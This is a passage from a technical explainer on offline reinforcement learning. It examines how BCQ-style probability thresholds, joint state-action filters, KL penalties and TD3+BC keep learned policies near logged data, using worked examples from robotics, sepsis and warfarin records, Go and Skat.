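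These calculations assume that the program samples exactly from the model. BCQ's model is a variational autoencoder, which turns random numbers into actions. In practice, the program clips those numbers to between −0.5 and 0.5, and about 62% of them would otherwise fall outside that range. Clipping keeps the candidates closer to typical recorded actions, so rare ones appear less often than the table suggests.

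With one sample and no adjustment, the continuous version of BCQ imitates the behaviour policy. As the number of samples grows and the permitted adjustment covers the whole range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. When Fujimoto and colleagues tested larger adjustments on expert data, the policy performed worse and its value estimates became less stable.

On simulated robots, BCQ was the only algorithm compared that matched or exceeded the behaviour policy on every task. As expected, simple imitation did better than BCQ on pure expert data. BCQ's advantage was clearest on a log of 100,000 transitions from an expert that chose actions at random 30% of the time and had heavy noise added to its other actions. BCQ strongly outperformed this noisy expert, while simple imitation and standard reinforcement learning did poorly.

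With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the generative model may have produced actions unlike those in the data. The policy still performed well in these runs, which they attribute to the part of the algorithm that resembles imitation.

Standard DDPG and BCQ also both learned two simple tasks, balancing a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of completely random actions. DDPG needed no constraint here because random actions covered these small problems well enough. BCQ did better on the reaching task, and its success on both tasks shows that it does not need competent demonstrations if the log covers the problem.

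### Actions with several components

Many decisions combine several choices, such as a setting for each joint of a robot. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (Beeson, Ireland and Montana, 2024) adapts BCQ to such decisions. Its largest task is to control a simulated dog with 38 separately controlled components. With three settings per component, there are about 10¹⁸ complete actions, too many for a network to have one output for each.

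Their value network instead has an output for each setting of each component, or 114 in total, and estimates the value of a complete action as an average:

Q(s,a) = [U₁(s,a₁) + U₂(s,a₂) + … + U₃₈(s,a₃₈)] / 38

Here Uᵢ is the contribution of the setting aᵢ chosen for component i. Each component has its own imitation policy and relative threshold. To calculate a target, the program finds the best permitted setting for each component separately and averages their contributions.

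An absolute threshold on complete actions would not work here. If the behaviour policy chose its preferred setting for each of the 38 components independently with probability 0.9, the most likely complete action would have a probability of 0.9³⁸, about 0.018. A threshold of 0.1 would remove every action, even though the policy is highly predictable. Checking each component separately avoids this and lets the agent combine familiar settings in ways that don't appear in the data.

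But a combination of settings can be rare or absent in the log even when each setting is common. Suppose half of the patients in a log received only drug A and the other half only drug B. Whether to give A and whether to give B are then two components, and for each drug, yes and no both have a probability of 0.5. All of these choices pass the filter, so the program may give both drugs together although no patient received both. Beeson and colleagues name drug interactions as a case in which averaging separate values can fail, and the filter would not catch this mistake.

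For the dog's trotting task, they varied the threshold on four kinds of data. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The "medium" agent performs about a third as well as the expert.

| Training data | τ = 0.025 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 57.8 | 85.0 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Medium and expert | 3.9 | 10.1 | 42.7 | 74.9 |
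| Medium | 39.8 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.1 |
| 45% random, 45% medium, 10% expert | 5.0 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 0.1 |

Stricter thresholds helped a lot when expert data made up much of the log. On the mostly poor data, BCQ failed at every setting, while three other offline methods scored between 43.4 and 45.1 at their best settings. BCQ also did poorly on this kind of data in the team's other tasks, where the other offline methods generally outperformed imitation.

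A calculation suggests one reason. Suppose all three agents visit a state in proportion to their shares of the log, and the medium agent and the expert prefer different settings for some component. The random agent chooses each of the three settings equally often. The medium agent's setting has a probability of 0.60, the expert's 0.25 and the remaining one 0.15. The ratio of the least likely setting's probability to the most likely one's is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. This version of the test keeps settings whose ratio equals τ, so none of the four thresholds would remove even the setting that only the random agent chooses.

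### Medical records

In *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of BCQ on hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each version chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. With 5 to 14 dose levels per treatment, they had 25 to 196 combinations to choose from.

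Standard BCQ treated every combination of the two treatments as a separate action, and an existing factored version added up a separate value for each treatment. Lee and colleagues also trained separate value and imitation networks, but on data that a learned model had altered to show the effect of one treatment at a time. Another network then combined the results. They tried eight BCQ thresholds, from 0 (Q-learning) to 0.9999 (effectively imitation).

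Lee and colleagues could judge the policies only from recorded patients. They averaged these patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose actual treatment the new policy would also have chosen. The estimate is unreliable if there are few such patients, so they also reported an effective sample size. Their version achieved better combinations of estimated outcome and effective sample size than the other two. They caution that this does not guarantee better results for real patients and that medical experts must examine the policies carefully.

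This kind of evaluation is also likely to favour strict thresholds, because a policy that agrees with the clinicians more often can be evaluated on more patients, whether or not the few changes it makes to their decisions are improvements.

Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the filter on the values themselves in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. They used records of 28,444 patients taking warfarin, a drug that reduces the risk of stroke by preventing blood clots. At each clinic visit, the program could keep the dose or change it by one of six amounts. The reward was 1 for each day a blood-clotting measure stayed in the target range.

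Visits were between one day and three months apart, so the team adjusted the target for the gap. If the next visit is k days later, the target is the discounted reward over those days plus γᵏ times the highest value of any permitted action at that visit. They compared this form of BCQ with a Double DQN that handled time in the same way but had no filter. On test patients, BCQ overestimated the actual returns by nearly an order of magnitude less than the Double DQN did.

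This comparison shows that the filter greatly reduced the inflation, but the comparison does not measure the overestimation exactly. The actual returns came from the doctors' decisions, while the values estimate what the learned policy would achieve, so part of the excess could be real improvement. Fatemi and colleagues also note that the excess was fairly constant during treatment, so it may have done less harm to the policy.

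In a small grid world, with logs of 100 to 10,000 transitions, BCQ had its largest advantage with the smaller logs, particularly when most recorded decisions were good. With more data, the unfiltered algorithms matched BCQ in some cases but never did better.

The way a log divides time can also change which actions the threshold permits. When the warfarin team filled in the days between visits and treated every day as a decision, BCQ learned a policy that mostly kept the dose unchanged. The team attributes this to the many repetitions of "maintain dose" in the filled-in data. Visits were 23 days apart on average, so at least 22 of every 23 daily entries, or about 96%, are "maintain dose". Unless the imitation network can tell clinic days from other days, no dose change can have a ratio above 0.05, and a threshold of 0.3 would exclude them all, even though the doctors' decisions are the same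 in both versions of the log.

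## Where to set the threshold, and what it gets wrong

A higher threshold removes more actions with unreliable value estimates, but also more good actions. Kumar and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one.

### The trade-off as a formula

Let Π be the set of policies that a program may consider, both in its training targets and in its final choice. An absolute threshold λ (ε in the paper's notation) gives the set

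Π_λ = {π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < λ}

A policy in this set never takes an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability below λ, but it may take any other action with any probability.

The suboptimality constant, α(Π), is the largest difference between two Q-learning targets calculated from the optimal action values, one with the maximum over all policies and the other with the maximum over Π. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the best action in the next state is worth 20 but the best permitted one is worth only 17. The targets then differ by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the optimal action is always permitted, α(Π) is 0.

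The concentrability coefficient, C(Π), measures how far the permitted policies can move away from the recorded states. For each number of steps k, c(k) is a limit on how many times more often permitted policies can reach a state than the state occurs in the log. If a state makes up 1% of the log but a permitted policy can be there 20% of the time after five steps, c(5) must be at least 20. The coefficient is a weighted average of these limits:

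C(Π) = (1 − γ)² Σ kγᵏ⁻¹ c(k)

C(Π) has its smallest value, 1, when Π contains only the single policy that produced the log. It is infinite if a permitted policy can reach a state that the behaviour policy never visits.

After many rounds of training, the average shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × C(Π) × δ̄ + α(Π)/(1 − γ)

Here δ̄ is an average fitting error over the recorded states, using in each state the permitted policy with the largest error. The proof in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of 2 in the first term, which does not change the trade-off. With γ = 0.9 and invented values for the other quantities, the formula gives:

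| Permitted policies | C(Π) | δ̄ | α(Π) | Bound on the shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5 | 1 | 0 | 450 + 0 = 450 |
| Those above a threshold | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 18 + 5 = 23 |
| Only the behaviour policy | 1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 9 + 27 = 36 |

A second theorem limits C for a threshold:

C(Π_λ) ≤ C(β) × [1 + γ(1 − λ)/((1 − γ) f(λ))]

The quantity f(λ) is the lowest frequency, under the behaviour policy, of any state that the permitted policies can reach. It affects the limit far more than λ itself does. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and C(β) = 1, the limit is 82 if the rarest such state has a frequency of 0.1, and 8,101 if the frequency is 0.001. In the second case, raising λ to 0.2 reduces the limit only to 7,201, unless the stricter threshold also makes the rare state unreachable.

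The earlier grid example from Kumar and colleagues' paper illustrates both terms. The agent starts in the top-left corner and should reach the bottom-left one, but the behaviour policy walks to the bottom-right with a few random moves. Unrestricted Q-learning has an α(Π) of 0 but a large C(Π), while the behaviour policy alone has a small C(Π) but a large α(Π). The support constraint keeps both fairly low.

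The constraint works here because the log contains random moves that form a route to the goal. If the recorded policy moved at random 10% of the time, choosing equally among the four directions, each direction it did not prefer would have a probability of 0.025. A threshold of 0.02 would keep the moves towards the goal, while a threshold of 0.1 would remove them and force the agent to follow the recorded policy to the wrong corner.

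### Good moves that people rarely play

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of a human playing the program's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000, and says that the move helped to win the game. It gives the same odds for Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth.

Both moves fall below a threshold of 0.1 by a factor of 1,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 would admit them, but also a great many others. Choosing an opening move at random from the 361 points on a Go board gives each point a probability of about 0.0028, and the lower threshold would admit any move with at least a 28th of that probability.

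Move 37's low probability shows that people seldom play such a move, but it is weak evidence of how good the move is. AlphaGo had other evidence from thousands of games against versions of itself and from looking ahead during play. A program trained only on human games would have had almost no results for moves like this one. It might have rated move 37 highly, but it might also have overrated many bad moves that were just as improbable. Suppose that out of every 100 rare moves it rated highest, one gained 20 points over the usual move and the other 99 lost 5 points each. Allowing them all would lose an average of 4.75 points per move, so the threshold would be worth having even though it excluded the good one.

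A threshold treats all permitted actions equally, however common they are. Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, describe it as a penalty of zero for every action above the threshold and infinity for every action below it. With a threshold of 0.1, an action with a probability of 0.11 is therefore penalised no more than one at 0.89. Goo and Niekum consider this useful when good decisions make up a small part of the log, since a penalty that favours frequent actions could prevent the policy from choosing the good ones. However, a slight drop in an action's imitation probability, from 0.101 to 0.099, is enough to forbid it.

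A threshold can also remove good actions when the log combines several policies. Suppose novices made 95% of the visits to a state and always chose A, while experts made the other 5% and always chose B. B is the better action, but its probability is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 removes it. If the state occurs 100,000 times in the log, the program ignores 5,000 recorded results of choosing B.

### Probabilities and counts

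The average of m independent results has a standard error of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. In Skat, the declaration network's typical error was about 30 points per game. If we use this figure for σ, the value estimates of actions that a threshold treats alike differ greatly in precision.

| Visits to similar states | Action's probability | Recorded results | Standard error | With λ = 0.1 |
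| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.10 | 3 | 17.3 | Kept |
| 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 12.2 | Kept |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 3.0 | Kept |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.9 | Removed |

The threshold keeps an estimate that could easily be wrong by 17 points and removes the most precise one. An error of 17 points is about four times the 4.1-point difference between clubs and spades on the ordinary Skat hand discussed earlier.

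These standard errors treat each group of similar states separately, but a neural network also learns from the same action in other states. This reduces the noise if the action has similar effects there. If the effects differ, the network can make the same kind of mistake as with Null Ouvert, and the error may be larger than the table suggests.

*Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* (Xi, Tang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every state occurs exactly N times in the log. Under this assumption, a probability does guarantee a count, because an action with a probability above λ has more than Nλ recorded results. The paper then derives an upper bound on the extrapolation error proportional to 1/√(Nλ), so four times as much data halves the bound.

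Real logs rarely contain the same number of visits to every state. To guarantee 100 results for each allowed action, λ would have to be 0.1 in a state with 1,000 visits and 0.001 in one with 100,000. No threshold could guarantee 100 results in a state with only 30 visits.

Xi and colleagues also prove that their bound is lower for thresholded methods than for unconstrained ones when λ is above 1/n, where n is the number of actions. This is exactly the range in which an absolute threshold can rule out every action, as in the Skat pick-up decision.

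### Filtering by the frequency of a state and action together

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, replace the action's probability with the frequency of the whole state-action pair. Their filter is

ζ(s,a) = 1 if μ̂(s,a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise

where μ̂(s,a) is the estimated share of log entries with that state and action. It equals the state's frequency multiplied by the action's probability in that state. In a log of n entries, b = 10/n requires ten examples.

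The Q-learning version of the method uses the target

r + γ max ζ(s′,a′)Q(s′,a′)

An excluded action therefore counts as worth 0. Liu and colleagues assume that no true value is below 0, so 0 is the most pessimistic estimate possible. In Skat, where a lost game has a negative score, 0 would be too high, and a designer would first have to add a constant to every final score so that none is negative.

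If every action in a state has a probability below b, the state gets a value of 0 and the program tends to avoid it. A relative action threshold keeps at least one action, whose estimated value then passes back to earlier states.

A probability threshold can pass actions that have very little data behind them. In a combination lock, for example, one of two actions at each step advances and the other ends the run. If the recorded policy chooses between them at random, it reaches the tenth state in only one run out of 512. A log of 1,000 runs then contains about two visits to that state, but each action there has a probability of 0.5 and passes almost any threshold. If one of those actions gives a reward of 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise gives nothing, its true value is 1, but it looks worth 10 if it was tried once and happened to give the reward.

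Liu and colleagues tested for such failures on two small problems, a two-step problem and a ten-step lock with two actions. They ran each algorithm 100 times at each log size and counted how often it found the optimal policy. Methods with action thresholds did poorly because they relied on value estimates from rarely visited states.

In the two-step problem, more data at first made the older methods perform worse. Small logs usually contained none of the rare events, larger ones contained a few misleading examples, and only very large ones contained enough to correct the errors. SPIBB, which falls back on the behaviour policy for rarely recorded actions, also did poorly when it had to estimate that policy from the same few examples. The joint filter succeeded in both problems. Liu and colleagues designed the problems to expose this weakness, so the results do not measure how common it is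 in practice.

They also tested the filter on CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the measurements into 10,000 states and collected 10,000 log entries from a good policy that chose actions at random between 10% and 90% of the time. The joint filter was the only method that did better than both imitation and unfiltered Q-learning at every level of randomness. However, each method used its best threshold from a short list, and choosing that threshold required trials in the environment. In most individual settings, the joint filter tied with SPIBB.

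For the one-legged Hopper robot, Liu and colleagues added a state filter to the continuous version of BCQ. The filter estimated how familiar each next state was and set the future value to roughly 0 for the least familiar 2%. Ordinary BCQ reached a good policy and then deteriorated, while the filtered version did not collapse. They write in the main text that the filter is the only difference, but according to their appendix, the new version also drew the actions for its targets directly from the imitation model, so the filter may not account for the entire improvement.

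### What the joint filter guarantees

Liu and colleagues' main theorem covers a version that alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. It assumes that the available value functions and policies can represent what the algorithm needs. If an optimal policy mostly stays within well-covered pairs, its advantage over the learned policy is, with high probability, at most a constant times

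[C√(L/n) + C·e + d] × V_max/(1 − γ)³

The terms are:

- C = U/b, where U is the highest frequency that any policy can give a single state-action pair at any step
- L, which grows with the logarithm of the number of value functions and policies under consideration
- e, the error in the estimated frequencies
- d, the share of time that the optimal policy spends in pairs with a frequency of at most 2b
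- V_max, the largest possible value

A higher b lowers C but raises d, much as a higher λ lowers the concentrability coefficient but raises the suboptimality constant. This bound improves on Kumar and colleagues' because C depends on a setting the designer chooses instead of on the frequency of the rarest reachable state. If the log does not cover an optimal policy well, a similar bound compares the result with the best policy the log does cover.

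The bound is too loose to predict performance, because its factor of 1/(1 − γ)³ is one million when γ = 0.99. The Q-learning version has a weaker guarantee, with an extra term that can remain even with unlimited data.

### When the imitation network is wrong

A threshold on estimated probabilities can fail even if the same threshold on the true ones would work. Suppose the imitation network reproduced the action frequencies from 30 visits to a state. An action would then pass a threshold of 0.1 if it was taken on at least three of those visits. An action with a true probability of 0.05 would pass about 19% of the time, and one with a true probability of 0.15 would fail about 15% of the time.

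In a new kind of state, the network has no relevant action frequencies to reproduce, but its probabilities still sum to 1. An action whose raw score is 5 higher than another's is 148 times as likely, whether or not the network was trained on similar states. The network can therefore assign a probability of 0.99 to an action that nobody ever took in such a state. Kang and colleagues often found that predictions drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. If that happens here, the probabilities will approach the actions' overall frequencies in the log, and any action that is common overall will pass the threshold, even if it is unsuitable in that state.

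The imitation network's confidence is therefore a poor test of whether a state is familiar. The imitation and value networks learned from the same log, so both extrapolate in unfamiliar states, and the imitation network may be least reliable where the value estimates need checking. The joint filter helps only if its frequency estimates reflect that the state is unusual.

With continuous actions, a network can also be wrong about familiar states if it uses the wrong kind of distribution. Suppose half of the drivers in a log steer left around an obstacle, at −1, and half steer right, at +1. A single bell curve fitted to these actions peaks at 0, which would steer the car into the obstacle. The density at −1 and +1 is only 61% of the peak, so a relative threshold of 0.7 would permit driving straight ahead and forbid both recorded actions.

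Goo and Niekum argue that such limits explain the poor results of earlier methods that explicitly imitated the behaviour policy. They used a score-based generative model, which can represent several separate groups of actions, and removed candidate actions with low estimated density. On 11 robotic manipulation datasets, their method scored 750 in total and BCQ scored 592. On one task, hanging up a tool, BCQ scored 0, the new imitation model alone scored 70 and the full method scored 71, so almost all of the gain on that task came from better imitation, although the methods also differ in other ways. Goo and Niekum checked their model on simple distributions with one-dimensional states and actions, but did not measure its errors in unfamiliar states.

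Even an accurate imitation network is less useful when the recorded choices are nearly random, because every action has a similar probability and a threshold removes either very few actions or nearly all. This may do no harm if the data cover every action well, since there is then less need for a filter. Kumar and colleagues found that an unconstrained actor–critic method often did well on data from robots acting completely at random, while the continuous version of BCQ did poorly.

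Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern after dividing an Atari agent's training log into parts with low, medium and high returns. Methods like BCQ did better with high-return data, while unconstrained methods did best with low-return data. They therefore suggest trying both kinds of method when returns are low.

They also tried removing the lowest-scoring episodes before running BCQ, which improved BCQ's results when they chose a suitable cut-off. In their analysis, keeping 60% of the data raises the bound on extrapolation error by a factor of 1.29. In environments with random outcomes, removing low-scoring episodes can also leave a sample of lucky results, which makes the remaining actions look better than they are.

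### Reaching unfamiliar states through permitted actions

A series of individually common actions can be extremely rare as a whole. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses actions that each have a probability of 0.15 under the behaviour policy, so they all pass a threshold of 0.1. In a game without chance events, a log of 1 million games would contain about 76 that followed the same path for the first five moves. After eight moves, the expected number is 0.26.

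Other sequences of moves may lead to the resulting position, so it is not necessarily new. If it is new, both networks have to extrapolate, the imitation network to estimate which actions are normal there and the value network to estimate what they are worth. The program can then choose an overestimated action that passes the threshold, and that action may lead to even less familiar positions.

This kind of drift can accumulate only slightly in the original Skat program, which applied its threshold to just two decisions per game. It is a greater risk for a robot that makes 1,000 decisions in an episode. In Kumar and colleagues' bound, drift corresponds to a low f(λ), because permitted actions lead to states that the behaviour policy rarely visits.

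A joint filter can stop the drift because every action in a rare state has a low joint frequency, even one that the behaviour policy takes there with probability 0.9. But the filter cannot guarantee that the agent never enters such a state. The full version of Liu and colleagues' theorem includes a loss term of V_max × d/(1 − γ) relative to a comparison policy that spends a share d of its time in excluded state-action pairs. With γ = 0.99, a share of 1% allows a loss of V_max, the entire range of possible values.

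An action threshold can be too strict, as well as too lenient, about which states a policy may reach. Kumar and colleagues note that constraining actions can be overly conservative compared with constraining the state distribution directly, especially when several policies produced the data. In the earlier example with novices and experts, the threshold would forbid the experts' action even if it led to a state that occurs thousands of times in the log.

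### What the mask leaves in the value network

On the ordinary Skat hand, the mask rules out Null Ouvert but doesn't correct its inflated estimate. The imitation probability of Null Ouvert was 0.002, so a threshold of 0.1 or 0.01 excludes it, but with a threshold of 0.001 the program declares it again.

The error can return even if the threshold stays the same. If a designer retrains only the imitation network on games from new players who declare Null Ouvert more freely, the contract may pass the threshold on hands where the value network still overestimates it. The error could also return if another program reused the value network without the mask, perhaps to judge how promising a hand is. An agent that began online practice with this network could correct the estimate by playing Null Ouvert, but it would lose some games first.

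Even if the program also filters its targets, as discrete BCQ does, it has no reliable labels for the values of excluded actions. A designer could train those estimates towards a very low number, but Goo and Niekum warn that making a network represent an extremely wide range of values could harm its generalisation. Their program keeps the infinite penalty for excluded actions out of the value network and considers only permitted actions.

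There is a good argument that false values outside the permitted set do not matter. Lin and colleagues point out that choosing from a list requires only ranking its actions correctly. If three permitted actions are worth 10, 8 and 3, a network that estimates them at 110, 105 and 90 still chooses the best one, and its estimates for excluded actions do not affect the choice.

This argument holds if the program always applies the mask, the mask excludes the badly estimated actions, and the remaining errors do not make a worse permitted action rank first. It does not justify using the values for another purpose, such as predicting a patient's outcome, where a value of 110 instead of 10 would be a serious error.

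Comparing more candidates from the imitation policy makes the mask less effective, acting like a lower threshold, as in the continuous version of BCQ. The table gives the success rates Lin and colleagues report as this happens, with values learned by IQL.

| Task | 1 candidate | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving two cubes | 5.3% | 69.3% | 77.1% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 62.4% |
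| 4 × 4 puzzle | 0.0% | 32.0% | 64.4% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

Choosing at random among 32 candidates succeeded only 6.7% of the time on the cube task, so the values were useful. But success fell when the program considered more than four candidates. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to unfamiliar actions with inflated values. Ordinary noise seems a less likely explanation, because if true values and errors were both normally distributed, with the same spread of errors for every candidate, the chosen action would still improve on average as the number of candidates grew.

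### Choosing a threshold without trials

A designer cannot use Kumar and colleagues' formula to choose a threshold, because calculating α(Π) requires the optimal values that the program is meant to learn. Testing several thresholds in the environment would show which works best, but the offline setting usually rules this out.

One way to set the threshold is to decide how precise an estimate must be. With a spread of 30 points, a standard error of 5 requires (30/5)² = 36 results, and a standard error of 3 requires 100. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest b = n₀/n, where n₀ is the number of examples the designer considers sufficient and n is the size of the log. Requiring 100 examples among the 21.8 million Skat declarations would give b = 0.0000046. This threshold makes sense only if the program groups similar hands, since very few exact hands occur 100 times.

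Keeping the required number of examples, n₀, fixed as the log grows also weakens the theorem's guarantee, because b shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the statistical error term grows with √n. The bound improves with more data only if n₀ grows faster than √n, so a designer with 100 times as much data would need to require more than 10 times as many examples. The bound is a worst case, so a fixed n₀ may still work well in practice.

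For continuous states and actions, where exact repeats are rare, Liu and colleagues suggest excluding a small percentage of the least familiar entries, as they did with 2% in Hopper. After training, a designer can calculate how often the learned policy's choices in the recorded states pass the filter. If very few do, the filter is removing too much, and Liu and colleagues advise retraining with a lower b.

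In Liu and colleagues' CartPole tests, data collected with more random actions needed a lower threshold b. Random actions spread the log over more state-action pairs, leaving fewer examples of each. At most 1/b pairs can have a frequency of at least b, so b = 0.001 keeps at most 1,000 of CartPole's 20,000 pairs. As a general guide, Liu and colleagues recommend the largest b that still keeps a significant fraction of the pairs.

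The same threshold may mean different things in different programs. Goo and Niekum used e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, for all their datasets, although they tuned two other settings for each group of datasets. Their actions are continuous, so this threshold is a probability density, which depends on the units and is not comparable with the Skat program's 0.1. For a robot with one joint, measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians would divide every density by about 57.

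A designer can also compare thresholds by how often they change the chosen action in the recorded states. If λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.2 lead to the same choice in 98% of those states, the setting matters only in the other 2%, and an expert can examine a sample of them. This shows how sensitive the policy is to the threshold, but the expert still has to judge which choice is better.

Another option is to estimate each policy's return from recorded outcomes, as in the sepsis study. This favours policies that agree with the log, and choosing the highest estimate brings back the problem of overestimation. If ten thresholds are equally good and their estimated returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will be about 4.6 points too high on average. In practice, this bias is smaller because the estimates come from the same log and their errors are partly shared.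 Using separate data for a final estimate removes the bias, but that estimate may still be very uncertain. Liu and colleagues caution that no offline algorithm in their Hopper comparison provides a sharp confidence interval for a policy's expected performance.

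## Constraining the policy without a probability cut-off

Many offline algorithms keep the learned policy close to the data without forbidding actions below a set probability. Some subtract a penalty that grows as the learned policy moves away from the behaviour policy. Others limit where, or how often, the learned policy may depart from the behaviour policy. These methods differ greatly in how well they protect against overvalued rare actions.

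### A penalty on divergence

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought several such algorithms into one framework, BRAC (behaviour regularised actor–critic). In each state, the policy maximises

E[Q(s,a)] − α D(π,β)

The first term is the average estimated value of the policy's actions, D measures how far the policy π is from the behaviour policy β, and α is the weight of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

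KL(π,β) = Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/β(a|s)]

This is 0 if the two policies are identical and large if π often takes actions that β rarely takes. If π always takes an action that β takes with probability 0.001, it is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

If the value estimates are fixed, calculus gives the best policy directly. Setting the derivative for each action's probability to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, leads to

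π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

Suppose one action has an imitation probability of 0.90 and an estimated value of 10. Another has a probability of 0.001 and an estimate of 30, which is far too high. The remaining actions have estimates low enough to ignore. At α = 2, the common action's weight is 0.90 × e⁵, or about 134, and the rare action's is 0.001 × e¹⁵, or about 3,269, so the policy takes the rare action 96% of the time. At α = 5, the weights are 6.65 and 0.40, so the policy usually takes the common action.

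The policy prefers the rare action when its estimate exceeds the common action's by more than α × log(0.90/0.001), or 6.8α. That is 13.6 points at α = 2 and 34.0 at α = 5. At α = 5, the policy therefore still prefers the common action if the rare action's estimate is 30, but not if it is 45. Even at an estimate of 30, it takes the rare action 5.7% of the time, 57 times as often as the behaviour policy did. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude the rare action even if its estimate were 1,000.

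The penalty can apply to the policy alone or also to the values. In the second version, the program subtracts the penalty from the next state's value when it calculates a training target, so the agent tends to avoid states where it would have to depart from the data later. This also reduces the amount of error that reaches earlier states:

| Method | Probability of the rare action | Next state's value in the target |
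| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty on the policy only, α = 2 | 96% | 29.2 |
| KL penalty on policy and values, α = 2 | 96% | 16.3 |
| KL penalty on the policy only, α = 5 | 5.7% | 11.1 |
| KL penalty on policy and values, α = 5 | 5.7% | 9.8 |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 0% | 10.0 |

A penalty strong enough to limit the effect of large errors also makes the policy less likely to choose the best of the well-covered actions. Suppose that on some Skat hand people declare clubs with probability 0.80 and spades with probability 0.15, and that the values are accurately estimated at 9.6 for clubs and 15 for spades. With a threshold of 0.1, the program always declares spades. With a KL penalty at α = 5, it declares spades only 36% of the time, although the data support both estimates.

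### How well penalties work in practice

Wu and colleagues tested these choices on four simulated robots. For each robot they recorded five logs of 1 million transitions from a partly trained policy, with different kinds of random variation in its actions. Penalising both the values and the policy worked slightly better in most cases than penalising the policy alone. The version with a KL penalty in the values clearly outperformed BCQ, though the team tuned only one of BCQ's constraint settings and noted that tuning others might have improved its results. Pure imitation never did better than the partly trained policy.

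These results depended on tuning that a designer with only offline data could not do. For each variant and robot, the team searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths, and chose the best combination by running the policies in the environment. They also tested whether the learned values could replace those trials, and found that high values did not reliably indicate a good policy, even when training was stable.

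KL-control, a special case of BRAC, includes the penalty in the values. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used it to train chatbots from recorded conversations, with rewards based on signs that people had responded well. The penalty kept the chatbot close to a pre-trained dialogue model. People who talked to the chatbots rated the KL-control versions significantly higher than versions trained with Q-learning or a discrete form of BCQ. The KL-control chatbots still used realistic language but had become more polite and cheerful.

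The method did worse outside dialogue. Its performance collapsed in several of the Atari games described earlier, and Kumar and colleagues found that on medium-quality robot data it usually performed about as well as imitation or worse. It probably succeeded in dialogue partly because the reference model already produced fluent sentences, so staying close to that model did little harm.

### An imitation loss added to the policy update

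A simpler penalty compares the policy's action directly with the recorded one. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a single change to the policy update of TD3, an actor–critic algorithm designed for online learning. In the resulting algorithm, TD3+BC, the policy outputs one action π(s) for each state, and training minimises

−wQ(s,π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

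where a is the recorded action. The weight w is a chosen constant k divided by the average size of the value estimates, so doubling every estimate does not change the balance between the two terms. A larger k gives the values more influence.

Suppose the recorded action in some state is always 0 and w = 0.02. If the estimated value rises by 20 for each unit the action moves away from 0, the loss is lowest at an action of 0.2. If the network wrongly extrapolates a rise of 100 per unit, the policy moves to 1.0. The imitation loss sets no fixed boundary, so a steep enough error can pull the policy any distance from the data. The squared difference also draws the policy towards the average of the recorded actions, which can cause the same mistake as the single bell curve fitted to drivers who pass an obstacle on either side.

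The method's main advantage is that it needs no imitation network and adds only one setting. In 2021 it matched the best offline algorithms. But that setting has to prevent overestimation without keeping the policy too close to the data, which is difficult when value errors are large.

In *B3C*, Kim and Sycara (2026) describe this problem for teams of agents, which have so many possible combined actions that many never appear in the data. They re-examined published results in which a team version of TD3+BC scored close to the average return in the dataset, while two other methods improved much more on poor data. Increasing k sometimes raised the score, but it often made the value estimates unstable or caused them to diverge. Kim and Sycara could use a larger k after they capped the next state's value in each target at the highest return in the dataset. The cap corrects the values and doesn't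 change the policy constraint.

### Matching a distribution or matching its support

The KL penalty is lowest when the learned policy takes every action as often as the behaviour policy does, which is called distribution matching. Support matching only requires the learned policy to avoid actions that the behaviour policy never or rarely takes, and does not limit how often it takes other actions.

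The difference is greatest when the recorded choices are nearly random. Kumar and colleagues point out that a policy forced to resemble such data will behave almost randomly, even if the data are good enough to learn a strong policy. Suppose the behaviour policy chose equally among ten actions on 10,000 visits to a state. Each action has about 1,000 results, and the agent accurately estimates that one action is worth 10 and the other nine are worth 0. A support constraint permits all ten, so the agent can always take the best one and receive 10. With a KL penalty at α = 5, it takes the best action only 45% of the time and receives an average of 4.5. With 100 equally likely actions and the same penalty, it would take the best one 7% of the time.

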